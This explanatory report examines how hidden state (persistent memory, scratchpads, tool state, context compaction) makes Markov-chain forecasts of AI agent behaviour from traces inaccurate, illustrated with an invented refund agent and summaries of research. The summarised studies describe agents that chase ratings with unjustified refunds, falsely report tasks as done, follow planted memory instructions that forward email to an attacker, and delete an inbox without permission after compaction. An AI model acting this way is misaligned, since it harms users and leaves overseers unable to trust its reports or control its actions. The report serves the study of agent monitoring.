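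Some higher-order models need fewer parameters. A context tree uses older steps only when, given the most recent ones, they improve the forecast. *Minimal Markov Models* (2010) gives a context tree's number of parameters as the number of branches times one less than the number of labels, so a tree with 100 branches and 25 labels has 2,400. The paper's own method reduces the number further by putting all histories with the same next-step probabilities into one category. For the refund agent, that could reduce the 2.1 million histories to two categories. But it is hard to assign a history to the right category when the log contains it once or not at all.

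By comparison, a model with the note as an explicit hidden variable would need 1,201 parameters, made up of two first-order tables of 600 and one number for the share of "approved" notes. But a model with few parameters can still be hard to learn. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that for some processes with hidden states, every efficient learning algorithm needs about as much data as the large table does. Their proof assumes a conjecture that certain logic problems are hard to solve. The refund agent is much simpler than the processes they construct.

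### Errors over long runs

Hidden state can also make a forecast wrong when the model has only two labels, Working and Failed. Suppose that 90% of runs have a 0.001 chance of failing at each step. In the other 10%, a faulty note in the agent's memory raises the chance to 0.1. The note doesn't appear in the log and never changes during a run.

An analyst has a large set of traces, each ending after 100 steps or at the first failure. The usual way to estimate a constant failure rate is to divide the number of failures by the number of steps at which a failure could have happened. On average, a trace contains 0.186 failures and 86.7 such steps, so the estimate is 0.00214 per step. The table compares the forecasts with the truth.

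| Steps | True chance of no failure | Constant-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.857 | 0.898 |
| 100 | 0.814 | 0.807 |
| 500 | 0.546 | 0.342 |
| 1,000 | 0.331 | 0.117 |

The forecast is almost perfect at 100 steps, where the traces end, because the fitting procedure sets the rate so that the expected number of failures over the logged steps equals the observed number. An analyst who compares only the success rates at 100 steps will therefore miss the model's errors elsewhere. The true risk at the first step is 0.0109, five times the estimate, and the forecast for 1,000 steps is about a third of the true value.

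Both errors have the same cause. Runs with the faulty note fail early, so they make up a shrinking share of the runs still working: 10% at the start, 1.4% after 20 steps, and 0.06% after 50. The constant rate averages over this change, so it is too low at the beginning, when many faulty runs are still active, and too high later, when almost none are.

Raising the model's order barely helps, because in a run that has worked for 50 steps, the last five labels are all Working with or without the faulty note. An order-5 model can treat the first few steps of a run separately, but it has to use a single rate after that. Geiger and Temmel describe the general pattern, in which two hidden states share a label, each can repeat, and they differ in how likely they are to repeat and to move elsewhere. A long series of that label doesn't show which hidden state is producing it, so no finite order is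 exact.

A model with a different failure rate for each step would fit the 100-step traces perfectly. If the analyst used its last rate for all later steps, it would also correctly forecast 0.331 at 1,000 steps. But the fitted rates would fall from 1.09% at the first step to about 0.1% by the fiftieth, and an operator might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, even though no run in this example does. The operator would do better to look for the faulty notes before each run starts.

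### Harm that starts after the traces end

The chain's predictions for long runs are too pessimistic in the two-risk example, but a hidden counter can make them far too optimistic.

Suppose the shop's rule against refunds over 500 dollars appears only in the first message of a session. The context fills up at step 150, so the harness shortens it, and the summary leaves out the rule. Soon afterward the agent starts paying larger refunds. The amount of text in the context acts as a counter that affects the agent's behavior, but none of the labels represent it.

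If the analyst has 1,000 traces of 100 steps each, none of the 100,000 steps contains a violation. If the violation rate were constant, that would be strong evidence of safety. The standard 95% upper limit on the rate would be 0.00003 per step, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation would be at least 97%, but the true chance is close to zero.

The note and the lock leave some evidence in the trace, such as an earlier payment or the start of a series of toggles, but the counter leaves none. An agent whose summary keeps the rule would produce the same logs for the first 100 steps, so no method that uses only those logs can distinguish the two agents. A model with a hidden state would have the same problem as a Markov chain, because nothing in the data would indicate the counter. Running some tests past step 150 would reveal the problem, as would reading the part of the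 harness that shortens the context.

### When hidden state does no harm

Kemeny and Snell describe two situations in which the earlier past does not improve a forecast. In one, called lumpability, even knowing the exact state would not change the prediction. A note about the customer's preferred greeting is harmless in this sense if it changes the wording of the agent's messages but not the labels that follow.

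The other is that the past gives no information about the hidden state beyond what the current label gives. If someone picks a new note at random before every claim, the note still determines whether the agent pays, but the probability of three payments really is 0.125. In general, if the note switches with probability *q* from one decision to the next, the probability of three payments is 0.5 × (1 − *q*)². This is 0.5 if the note never changes, 0.405 if it switches one time in ten, and 0.125 if it is equally likely to switch or stay.

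If an operator in the two-risk example split 1,000 steps into ten sessions of 100, each with a fresh chance of having the faulty note, the probability of no failure would be 0.814¹⁰, or about 0.128. The constant-rate forecast of 0.117 is close to that, although it was badly wrong for one continuous run. The accuracy of a forecast made from the same traces therefore depends on whether the hidden state persists between sessions.

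Some merged models are correct only for runs that start in the usual way. Kemeny and Snell give an example with three states, two of which share a label. From certain starting distributions, one of these two states is exactly twice as likely as the other whenever the label appears, so the sequence of labels is a Markov chain. If the process instead starts in the more likely of the two, the chance of leaving the label at the next step is 0 after one history and about 0.73 after another. A chain that predicts ordinary runs well could fail similarly when an operator restarts the agent from an unusual saved state.

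Whether hidden state matters also depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the note example, the first-order chain gives the correct average of 1.5 payments per three claims, because an average doesn't depend on how payments cluster within runs. A shop that only needs to budget for refunds across thousands of customers could safely use the chain. But it gives wrong answers to questions about whole runs, such as how often a customer has every claim paid.

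Sharan and colleagues make the best general case for models with a short memory. They prove that the best model of order *k* averages at most *I*/*k* more error per step than a predictor that knows the whole past and how the process works, where *I* is the information that the past contains about the future. For a process with *n* hidden states, *I* is at most log₂ *n* bits, however long the hidden state lasts. The error is limited because a surprising step must provide information about the hidden state, and there is only so much of that information.

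The refund agent's note contains one bit, so with 20 routine steps between decisions, this result limits an order-20 model's average error to 1/20 of a bit per step. The actual average is close to that limit, at 1/21, because the model predicts every routine step perfectly and is wrong by a full bit at each decision after the first. The model is therefore excellent by the usual measure, even though it can't predict whether the agent is about to pay.

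Sharan and colleagues similarly write that their theorem counts against judging models by average error in settings where long-range dependence matters. They suggest scoring predictions only at selected steps, which for the refund agent would be those where it pays or declines.

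## How does memory that outlives a session change what an agent does?

The note that decides every claim in the refund shop is made up, but memory has had similarly large effects on real language models. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent lessons from its own earlier programming work. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the language model had not changed. A chain fitted to traces from before it had these lessons would have predicted a refusal almost every time.

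### How a memory store works

Something first has to trigger a write to memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, which ChatGPT uses, the language model decides during a conversation that something is worth keeping and calls a memory tool. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and chooses what to save, sometimes after the agent has already replied. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, has a simpler system. It keeps its memory in plain text files that the agent reads and edits directly, according to *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

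In a later session, the system has to choose which memory entries to load. It can pick those closest in meaning to the user's request, use a second language model to pick the relevant ones, or load them all. The loaded entries become part of the context. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, describe the language model's input as four consecutive pieces of text: the standing instructions, memories, tool descriptions and user's request.

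Whether a trace contains these operations depends on what carries them out.

| Operation | Carried out by | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Language model, through a tool or file edit | Yes, as a tool call |
| Write | Separate memory manager | Usually not |
| Retrieval | Language model, through a recall tool or by opening a file | Yes, with the result |
| Retrieval | Harness or manager, before the language model responds | Usually not |
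| Insertion into the prompt | Harness | Only if the log keeps full prompts |

If an assistant writes memories through a tool but loads them all automatically, Monday's trace would show it writing an entry, but Tuesday's would not show it reading that entry. Even when both steps are visible, an abstraction that labels them "Save note" and "Read note" discards the note's content.

Agents may also store what they learn outside the designated memory store. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six forms, including log files, changes to Python code and edits to the file that holds the agent's core instructions. An analyst who recorded only calls to a memory tool would miss most of these.

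### Lessons from ordinary work

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems and turned its attempts into written strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, once without the strategies and once with them in the prompt. With the strategies, the agent refused less often, and the share of requests it successfully complied with rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

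The second prompt changed the content of the memory and also told the agent to learn from its earlier tasks. A control with the same instruction but irrelevant text in place of the lessons would have shown how much they contributed to the drop. This distinction matters less for a trace-based model, because its visible state includes neither the lessons nor the instruction.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether memory can lead an agent to pursue good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each giving the agent six past interactions, three successful and three failed, and a new request. In this "static" test, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had succeeded before, at the expense of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases; one medical agent, for example, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

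The paper reports an unsafe rate of zero for all seven models when they have no memory. That may be partly an artifact of the scoring, because the automated judge is instructed to check whether memory led the agent to an inappropriate decision, and an agent without memory can't fail that test.

### The collapse at round 60

In the "dynamic" test, the memory built up by itself. One language model played a customer, another played a service agent, and an evaluator rated each exchange. The agent stored the ratings and consulted them in later rounds. The test ran for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave the agent ten test requests.

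The agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The exact round means little because this was a single simulation with few test requests at each check, but the sequence of events is still informative.

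If an analyst fitted a chain to the first 59 rounds, nearly all the data would come from before the store contained a rewarded refund. The chain's row for a customer request would therefore describe how the agent behaved with that earlier memory. Its behavior after the collapse requires a different row, and the log contains few or no examples from which to estimate it.

The refund that caused the change may well have been in those 59 rounds, but a chain treats a refund as an outcome of one session, with no influence on the next. In an invented example, an agent grants an unjustified refund in 2% of rounds until one earns a high rating, and in 90% of rounds after that. The first unjustified refund always earns a high rating. If it comes in round 59, the chain estimates a rate of 1 in 59 and predicts 0.7 unjustified refunds over the next 41 rounds, while the true expected number is about 37.

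Identical copies of this agent would also diverge. About 30% would finish round 59 without an unjustified refund, and 13% would finish round 100 without one. Traces pooled from many shops would mix copies that had an unjustified refund with copies that did not.

To foresee the collapse, the analyst would have needed evidence from outside this log, such as a test in which someone deliberately places a rewarded refund in the agent's memory, roughly as the 40 prepared cases do.

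### Newer models on the same kind of test

Liu and colleagues, whose report shares several authors with the earlier paper, ran 40 prepared cases of this kind on 11 newer models. The averages below cover all 11 models.

| Area | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

In sales, some failures occurred even in the baseline without memory. In customer service, though, ten of the 11 models went from giving unsafe responses 0% or 10% of the time without memory to at least 90% with it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memory. An operator who changes language models therefore can't assume that the same memory will have the same effect.

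Both groups tried to reduce these effects by changing the prompt. Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were only for reference, which lowered the average unsafe rate in their prepared cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Liu and colleagues added safety instructions for the newer models, but the results were inconsistent. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales.

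Accumulated memory doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues also let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four language models and tried to hijack each one 30 times. The attacks succeeded less often on all four. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the rate fell from 23% to 13%, though for two of the models the drop was a single attempt. The researchers point out that many popular posts on Moltbook were about security, which may explain the result. A chain fitted before those 48 hours would also be out of date here, but it would overestimate how often attacks succeed.

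### Separating memory from a changing workload

An agent can behave worse over time for reasons unrelated to its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an email agent 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering 20 months as the company approached collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated whether or not the agent had memory. The messages had become more sensitive, so the rising number of violations in the log was not evidence that memory was responsible.

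The researchers therefore held the requests fixed and varied only the memory. They saved a copy of the store after every 200 interactions, ran the same 40 requests with each copy, and compared the answers with those of an agent that had no memory. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered the same request safely and the unsafe content came from a stored entry.

On two simulated streams of office work, the violation rate rose as the store grew. It reached roughly 30% to 50% with designs that search the whole store for related entries, but stayed between about 10% and 20% with a design that keeps only recent entries. The researchers had picked requests that were prone to violations, so these are not estimates for deployed assistants. The violations occurred even though nobody had planted anything in the stores. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant at a medical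 practice answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records.

Shuffling the stored interactions left most of the increase in place. This is mildly encouraging for anyone modeling such an agent, because if the contents of the store matter more than their order, adding a summary of them to the model's state might be enough.

The amount of memory also matters, even when the added content is irrelevant. In tests on OpenClaw and a similar platform, each task had its own stored note in which the agent had recorded an unsafe way of working. The researchers left that note unchanged and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of routine, unrelated notes. Agents then exposed passwords and keys more often in all seven combinations of language model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on the other platform, though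 with only 20 tasks, that means two and six failures.

### Changes that the labels miss

Memory can change what an agent does without changing the sequence of steps. Dabas and colleagues gave agents harmless facts about a user's private life, then a professional task to which those facts were irrelevant. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalog. The memory doesn't change which tool call is right, but it may lead the agent to set the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

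Across eight models, 38% to 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse when the memories expressed a relevant trait such as impatience. With neutral memories of the same length and style, the range was 5% to 12%. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to produce as large an effect as possible, so they describe the benchmark as a worst-case stress test. Part of the effect came from words the memories shared with the tool's settings. When the researchers replaced each set of memories with one written for another scenario, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

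A chain whose labels are tool names would be identical before and after such a change. It could predict every next label correctly even if the agent did the wrong thing in most runs. If the log keeps the arguments of tool calls, using a separate label for each setting would reveal the change.

### Memory that helps, and then stops helping

Developers add memory because it can improve agents' performance. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory store that compares several attempts at the same task, keeps the lessons that separate good attempts from bad ones, and merges or corrects older entries. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 72.9% of the tasks in WebArena, up from 64.2% without memory. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, its score rose from 81.5% to 88.5%. Two older memory methods made almost no difference on WebArena, with scores of 64.0% and 64.4%.

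These gains also change the traces. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares agents that remember only their successes with agents that remember only their failures, across 720 tasks for each kind of memory. The agents that remembered successes finished in fewer turns, while those that remembered failures found more of the tools a task needed. In *Mem²Evolve* (2026), most of the improvement came from a small initial memory, and further entries added less and less. If that pattern holds generally, a chain fitted during an agent's first weeks will go out of date fastest.

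Memory's effect on performance can also reverse over time. When Song and colleagues kept adding experiences to an agent's memory without merging or correcting them, its performance first improved and then fell below that of an agent with no memory. An analyst who extrapolated from the early improvement would have wrongly predicted that memory would continue to help.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Experience Rot* that the same kind of experience can help or harm an agent. They built small simulated services, such as a task list, whose rules can change without notice. For example, priority 1 might be the highest in one version and the lowest in the next. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with experience of the current version in 100%, and agents with experience of the other version in 23%. The experience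 in this comparison came from earlier in the same conversation, but the researchers found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills.

The traces of the last two groups look almost the same. Agents with experience rarely consult the documentation, whether or not their experience is current. They make the call that worked before, and the service accepts it with the same reply. In 92% of the failed runs, the agent then told the user that the task was done. A chain with labels for looking up, writing and reporting would therefore give nearly the same forecast for a group that always succeeds and a group that fails three times in four. If the agents also read back the stored result, that extra step would distinguish the two groups.

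These studies show that memory changes behavior, sometimes drastically, but none of them fitted a Markov chain. The error in a chain's forecast would also depend on its labels and on how often the memory changes while the analyst collects traces.

### Planted memories

The most extreme cases come from security research, in which an outsider gets an assistant to store something false. Pulipaka and colleagues separately measured whether the assistant stored the false memory, whether a later conversation retrieved it, and whether it then affected the assistant's behavior.

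Attacks on six models tried to plant memories that would change an agent's actions. Storage rates ranged from 6.5% to 97% when the language model wrote its own memories, and from 5.5% to 82.5% when a separate memory manager wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in both setups, and the next lowest rates were 67% and 46.5%. The attacks came from an automated search for effective ones. A simpler attack worked on the two GPT models in at most 3% of cases.

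What happened next depended heavily on the topic of the later conversation.

| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Once retrieved, it changed the agent's actions | 60–89% | 6–17% |

For Kimi-K2.6, multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives a 78% chance that a stored memory will affect how the model handles a related request and a 2% chance for an unrelated one. An auditor whose traces contained only unrelated requests would estimate the risk at about 2%.

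These rates come from simulated assistants. The researchers also took attacks that had succeeded in simulation and tried them on the live web interfaces of three commercial assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25. This small test measured only storage, and it is the only measurement here made on commercial assistants as users encounter them. The other studies ran language models in simulated or isolated environments, except for the agents that visited Moltbook.

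### When the effect comes sessions later

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) set up a test in which an agent could store a harmful instruction in session one and could follow it in session four, with two ordinary sessions in between. The harness wiped the conversation before each new session. The instruction was to forward all outgoing email to an outside address so that the attacker could obtain a confidential document. Leong simulated the email tools, so the paper makes no claim about rates in deployment.

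Seven of 29 hosted models and model versions from three companies sent email to that address in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more did so in some runs. In a separate experiment, Leong selected open-weight models that were vulnerable. Removing the memory-recall tool cut the rate from 99.6% to zero in the seven of those models with reproducible results, which is good evidence that the memory store carried the instruction from one session to the next.

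Raising a chain's order can't capture this delay if the analyst treats each session as a separate trace, because the model starts session four with no history. If the analyst joins the sessions, the order has to span everything the agent did in sessions two and three. The write and the recall were both tool calls in Leong's setup, so a full log would contain them, but a chain would still need to carry the content of the write forward.

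An agent can also store an instruction without acting on it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 often stored the instruction but never sent anything to the outside address in 40 runs each. With no failures in 40 runs, the standard 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%. But the request in session four had asked only for a draft, and these models hardly sent any email. In an exploratory follow-up, Leong supplied the text of the email and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 then sent email to the outside address in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

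## How do scratchpads, in-context learning and tool state carry history within a session?

An agent without a memory store starts every session the same way, but its later steps still depend on what happened earlier in the session. That history has to be either in the text the language model rereads or in the systems behind the agent's tools.

### A plan lasts only if it is in the text

Language models keep nothing between calls, which *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) calls statelessness. Providers often save a model's intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but the model would get the same values by processing the text again.

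If the refund agent decides at step two to decline any claim above 100 dollars but writes nothing down, the decision no longer exists at step five. The model may or may not reach it again from the same facts. If the agent writes the decision in its scratchpad, and the harness sends the scratchpad back with each request, the decision can last for the whole session. Perrier and Bennett conclude that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how the earlier text is selected, summarized and resent.

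*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from 2024 and 2025 could hold a choice they had not written down. In one game, the user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asks about a single number, such as "Is it 4?" The researchers asked each model each of the ten questions 200 times, in separate conversations. If a model picks a number each time, its ten probabilities of answering yes must add up to 1, whichever numbers it prefers. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they almost always answered no.

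An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the correct value. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, so it was probably not holding a number either. With little randomness in its output, it answered yes to 7 about 90% of the time and almost never to any other number. That gives a total near 1, but it reflects a fixed bias toward 7 rather than a number picked during the game.

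Another game provides weaker evidence. The model thinks of an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step, the figure rose only to 21%, so most of the contradictions must have had a cause other than not being told the object.

Written reasoning made a much bigger difference in a number trick. The model thinks of four numbers, follows instructions to copy, move and remove them, and then names two numbers that must match if it has followed the steps. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded in more than 26% of trials. Among models that reason in text before answering, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 96.7%, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36%. The earlier replies contained no numbers, so the successful models probably picked four numbers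 at the end and worked through all the steps in their reasoning.

### Keeping a secret requires private memory

An agent that sees only the conversation also has trouble hosting a game of Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that such an agent cannot both keep the transcript compatible with more than one word and answer consistently with one fixed word.

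Suppose the display reads "_ a t" and the player guesses C. If the secret is "cat", the host must fill in the letter, and if it is "hat", the host must say no. The agent's reply *y* comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the conversation so far, *H*, and the new guess, *x*:

*y* ~ π(· | *H*, *x*)

The formula does not include the secret word. Since *H* and *x* are the same for both words, the agent is equally likely to fill in the letter whichever word is the secret, and it can't be right in both cases. It could avoid the problem by announcing the word at the start, but then the word would not be secret.

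The proof works only if both words are possible after the same conversation. An agent that always picked "cat" could answer consistently without any private memory, much as GPT-4o could keep saying yes to 7. This exception is harmless for a trace-based model, because the word is the same in every run and the transition probabilities already reflect it.

To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues let each game run for four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether the secret was one of five candidates that fitted all the clues, including the word the agent had just revealed. The agent passed only if it said yes to that word and no to the rest. A second task used the same test with an agent playing a patient with a hidden illness, as practice for medical students. The table gives the range of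 scores across four open-weight models.

| What the agent could use | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Conversation and an existing memory system | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Conversation and private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems barely helped with Hangman because they store what the participants said, and the agent never stated its secret word. The private notes worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the text. Qwen3-32B had the lowest diagnosis score in each of the last two rows, and it tended to name the illness during the conversation.

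Private notes make the game work, but they also create hidden persistent state. If an agent's replies depend only on the conversation, a complete transcript contains everything that lasts from one turn to the next. Once the agent has private notes, two games can have identical transcripts up to the guess of C and then continue differently because the notes contain different secret words. Baldelli and colleagues expect agents to need private notes in negotiation and tutoring too. A refund agent that bargains over partial refunds, for example, would need to remember its upper limit without telling the customer. Developers therefore have a good reason to add hidden state, even though it makes trace-based models wrong.

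Some harnesses already keep a model's reasoning between requests. Baldelli and colleagues describe chat interfaces that discard it after each turn, but OpenAI's Codex harness sends it back in a form that only OpenAI can decrypt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that even when analysts can read the reasoning, it is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their decisions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly finds that models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

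Reasoning that a model never writes down does not carry history forward, because none of it remains at the next call. But without a record of that reasoning, it is harder for an analyst to tell which part of the context the agent is acting on.

### Working out the state of a tool

A full trace can determine a tool's current state even when no step shows it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system to study this. It has three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It sees all the lock settings at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether that file is now locked.

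A simple program can replay the log and recover the exact state of every lock. But a Markov chain whose labels are command and event names does not retain whether the number of flips is odd or even, as with the Toggle label.

The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and always had the full history of events and commands in their prompts. The researchers varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. They measured how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file.

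Without reasoning, this violation rate was 22.8% for Qwen3-8B and 15.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models reasoned before each command, it fell to 1.4–2.3% for Qwen3-8B and 3.4–4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Removing earlier reasoning from the prompt made almost no difference in these eight-turn runs, so the benefit came mostly from reasoning just before acting. In sixteen-turn runs, however, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

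An agent's reasoning becomes hidden state when the harness keeps it across turns and the log omits it, because the log is then missing something that can affect every later step. If the harness deletes the reasoning after each turn, it affects one command and then disappears, so a log of the events and commands still contains everything that lasts.

Old notes can also make an agent perform worse. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and added an event that locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 10 cases if its notes had been removed, and in 31 if they were still in the prompt. The events and commands were identical in both conditions, so an analyst who had logged only those could not explain why the agent broke the rule about three times as often with its notes.

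The true lock settings were not enough to predict what the agent did. On a fixed set of prompts, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 49% without reasoning, 32% when the researchers inserted a correct table of all the locks, and 6% when they inserted the model's own reasoning. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked. In the original runs without reasoning, too, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files concerned a file whose last stated setting was "locked" and had not changed since. Most of those errors were therefore not failures to keep track of the flips.

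The conclusions in the agent's reasoning were a much better guide to its next command. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 of them when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

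Replaying the log to recover the tool state may therefore not be enough for a trace-based model. The refund agent acts on what it takes the payment record to contain, which can differ from its actual contents. The file system is tiny and both models come from one developer, so the percentages may not hold for larger agents.

### The same request, early and late

Through in-context learning, everything an agent has read in a session can affect how it responds to the next message, even if the agent wrote no notes. This includes material that has nothing to do with how it should behave.

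Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by asking a model a question, giving it an activity that filled its context, and asking again. They compared the model's answers before and after the activity, as well as the actions it chose when a task offered options on either side of the issue. In the debates and persuasion sessions, four models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model. In the reading and research tasks, six models studied political writings and then answered questions on issues such as gun control. The ranges show how often responses changed.

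| Activity | Stated view changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 24–55% | 18–41% |
| Persuasion | 24–73% | 19–43% |
| Reading | 7–27% | 9–26% |
| Research | 2–11% | 8–25% |

GPT-5 had the largest changes in stated views, at 55% after debate and 73% after persuasion. These percentages include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked twice. Such changes could account for much of the change after research. Chance is a less likely explanation for the reading results, because the models' stated views usually moved toward the politics of what they had read.

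The amount of context also mattered. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, their stated views changed within the first few rounds, but their actions changed further as the conversation went from two rounds to ten. Longer reading of conservative texts also produced larger changes in stated views, while progressive texts either changed them early or mostly did not change them.

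A Markov chain gives the same forecast for a request in round two and an identical request in round ten. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for an exception ten times in every conversation, whatever the answers. The chance of approval is 5% the first time and rises by five percentage points with each request, reaching 50% at the tenth. A chain fitted to these conversations would give every request the average chance, 27.5%. If the shop used the chain to predict the effect of a limit of three requests per customer, it would forecast at least one approval in 62% of conversations, while the true figure is 27%.

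The shop could fix this model by numbering the requests, since the chance of approval depends only on how many there have been. A real agent's behavior also depends on what its context contains. A step counter would treat an agent that has read 80,000 words by a conservative author the same as one that has read 80,000 words by a progressive author, even though their views may have moved in opposite directions.

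It is also hard to tell which part of the context to record. Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic and found no consistent drop in the effect. They conclude that the effect comes from the broader framing of the text, not from particular facts. If so, checking whether the agent had read a few key sentences would not capture the change. However, their measure of relatedness was rough, and they describe the mechanism as unclear.

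### When a summary drops an instruction

The context can also shrink. When the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, the agent can lose an instruction it has followed from the start.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that an agent built with OpenClaw had deleted user Summer Yue's inbox, although she had told it to ask first. The workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained in a post, reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction, "don't action until I tell you to."

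This was Yue's own diagnosis of a single incident, but an experiment modeled on the incident supports it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and not to act without permission. When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, and the agent received a scripted message to continue. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

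The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the instruction. The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message each, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would, but the difference is large.

A chain would average the two groups into a single 30% chance of unauthorized deletion after the message to continue. Labeling these steps "after compaction" would separate them from the earlier ones, when the agent never deleted anything. But it would not separate the sessions that kept the instruction from those that lost it, because that difference is in the text of the summary.

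Losing the sentence was probably not the only cause, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction. In one session that Wang and Zhang's team describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes compaction from a slower effect, in which an instruction stays in the context but models follow it less as the conversation gets longer. In a log, compaction can change an agent's behavior from one step to the next, while the slower effect would show up gradually. In the inbox experiment, no deletions occurred before compaction, which suggests that the slower effect played little part.

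Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept 81% of the instructions in 44 real coding sessions. The 17% figure may be too low for ordinary use, because that study mostly used smaller models and joined unrelated conversations in two of its three settings.

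Even in the real sessions, summaries dropped the instructions that matter most for safety at the highest rates. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. An agent can also work out what it was building from its files, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

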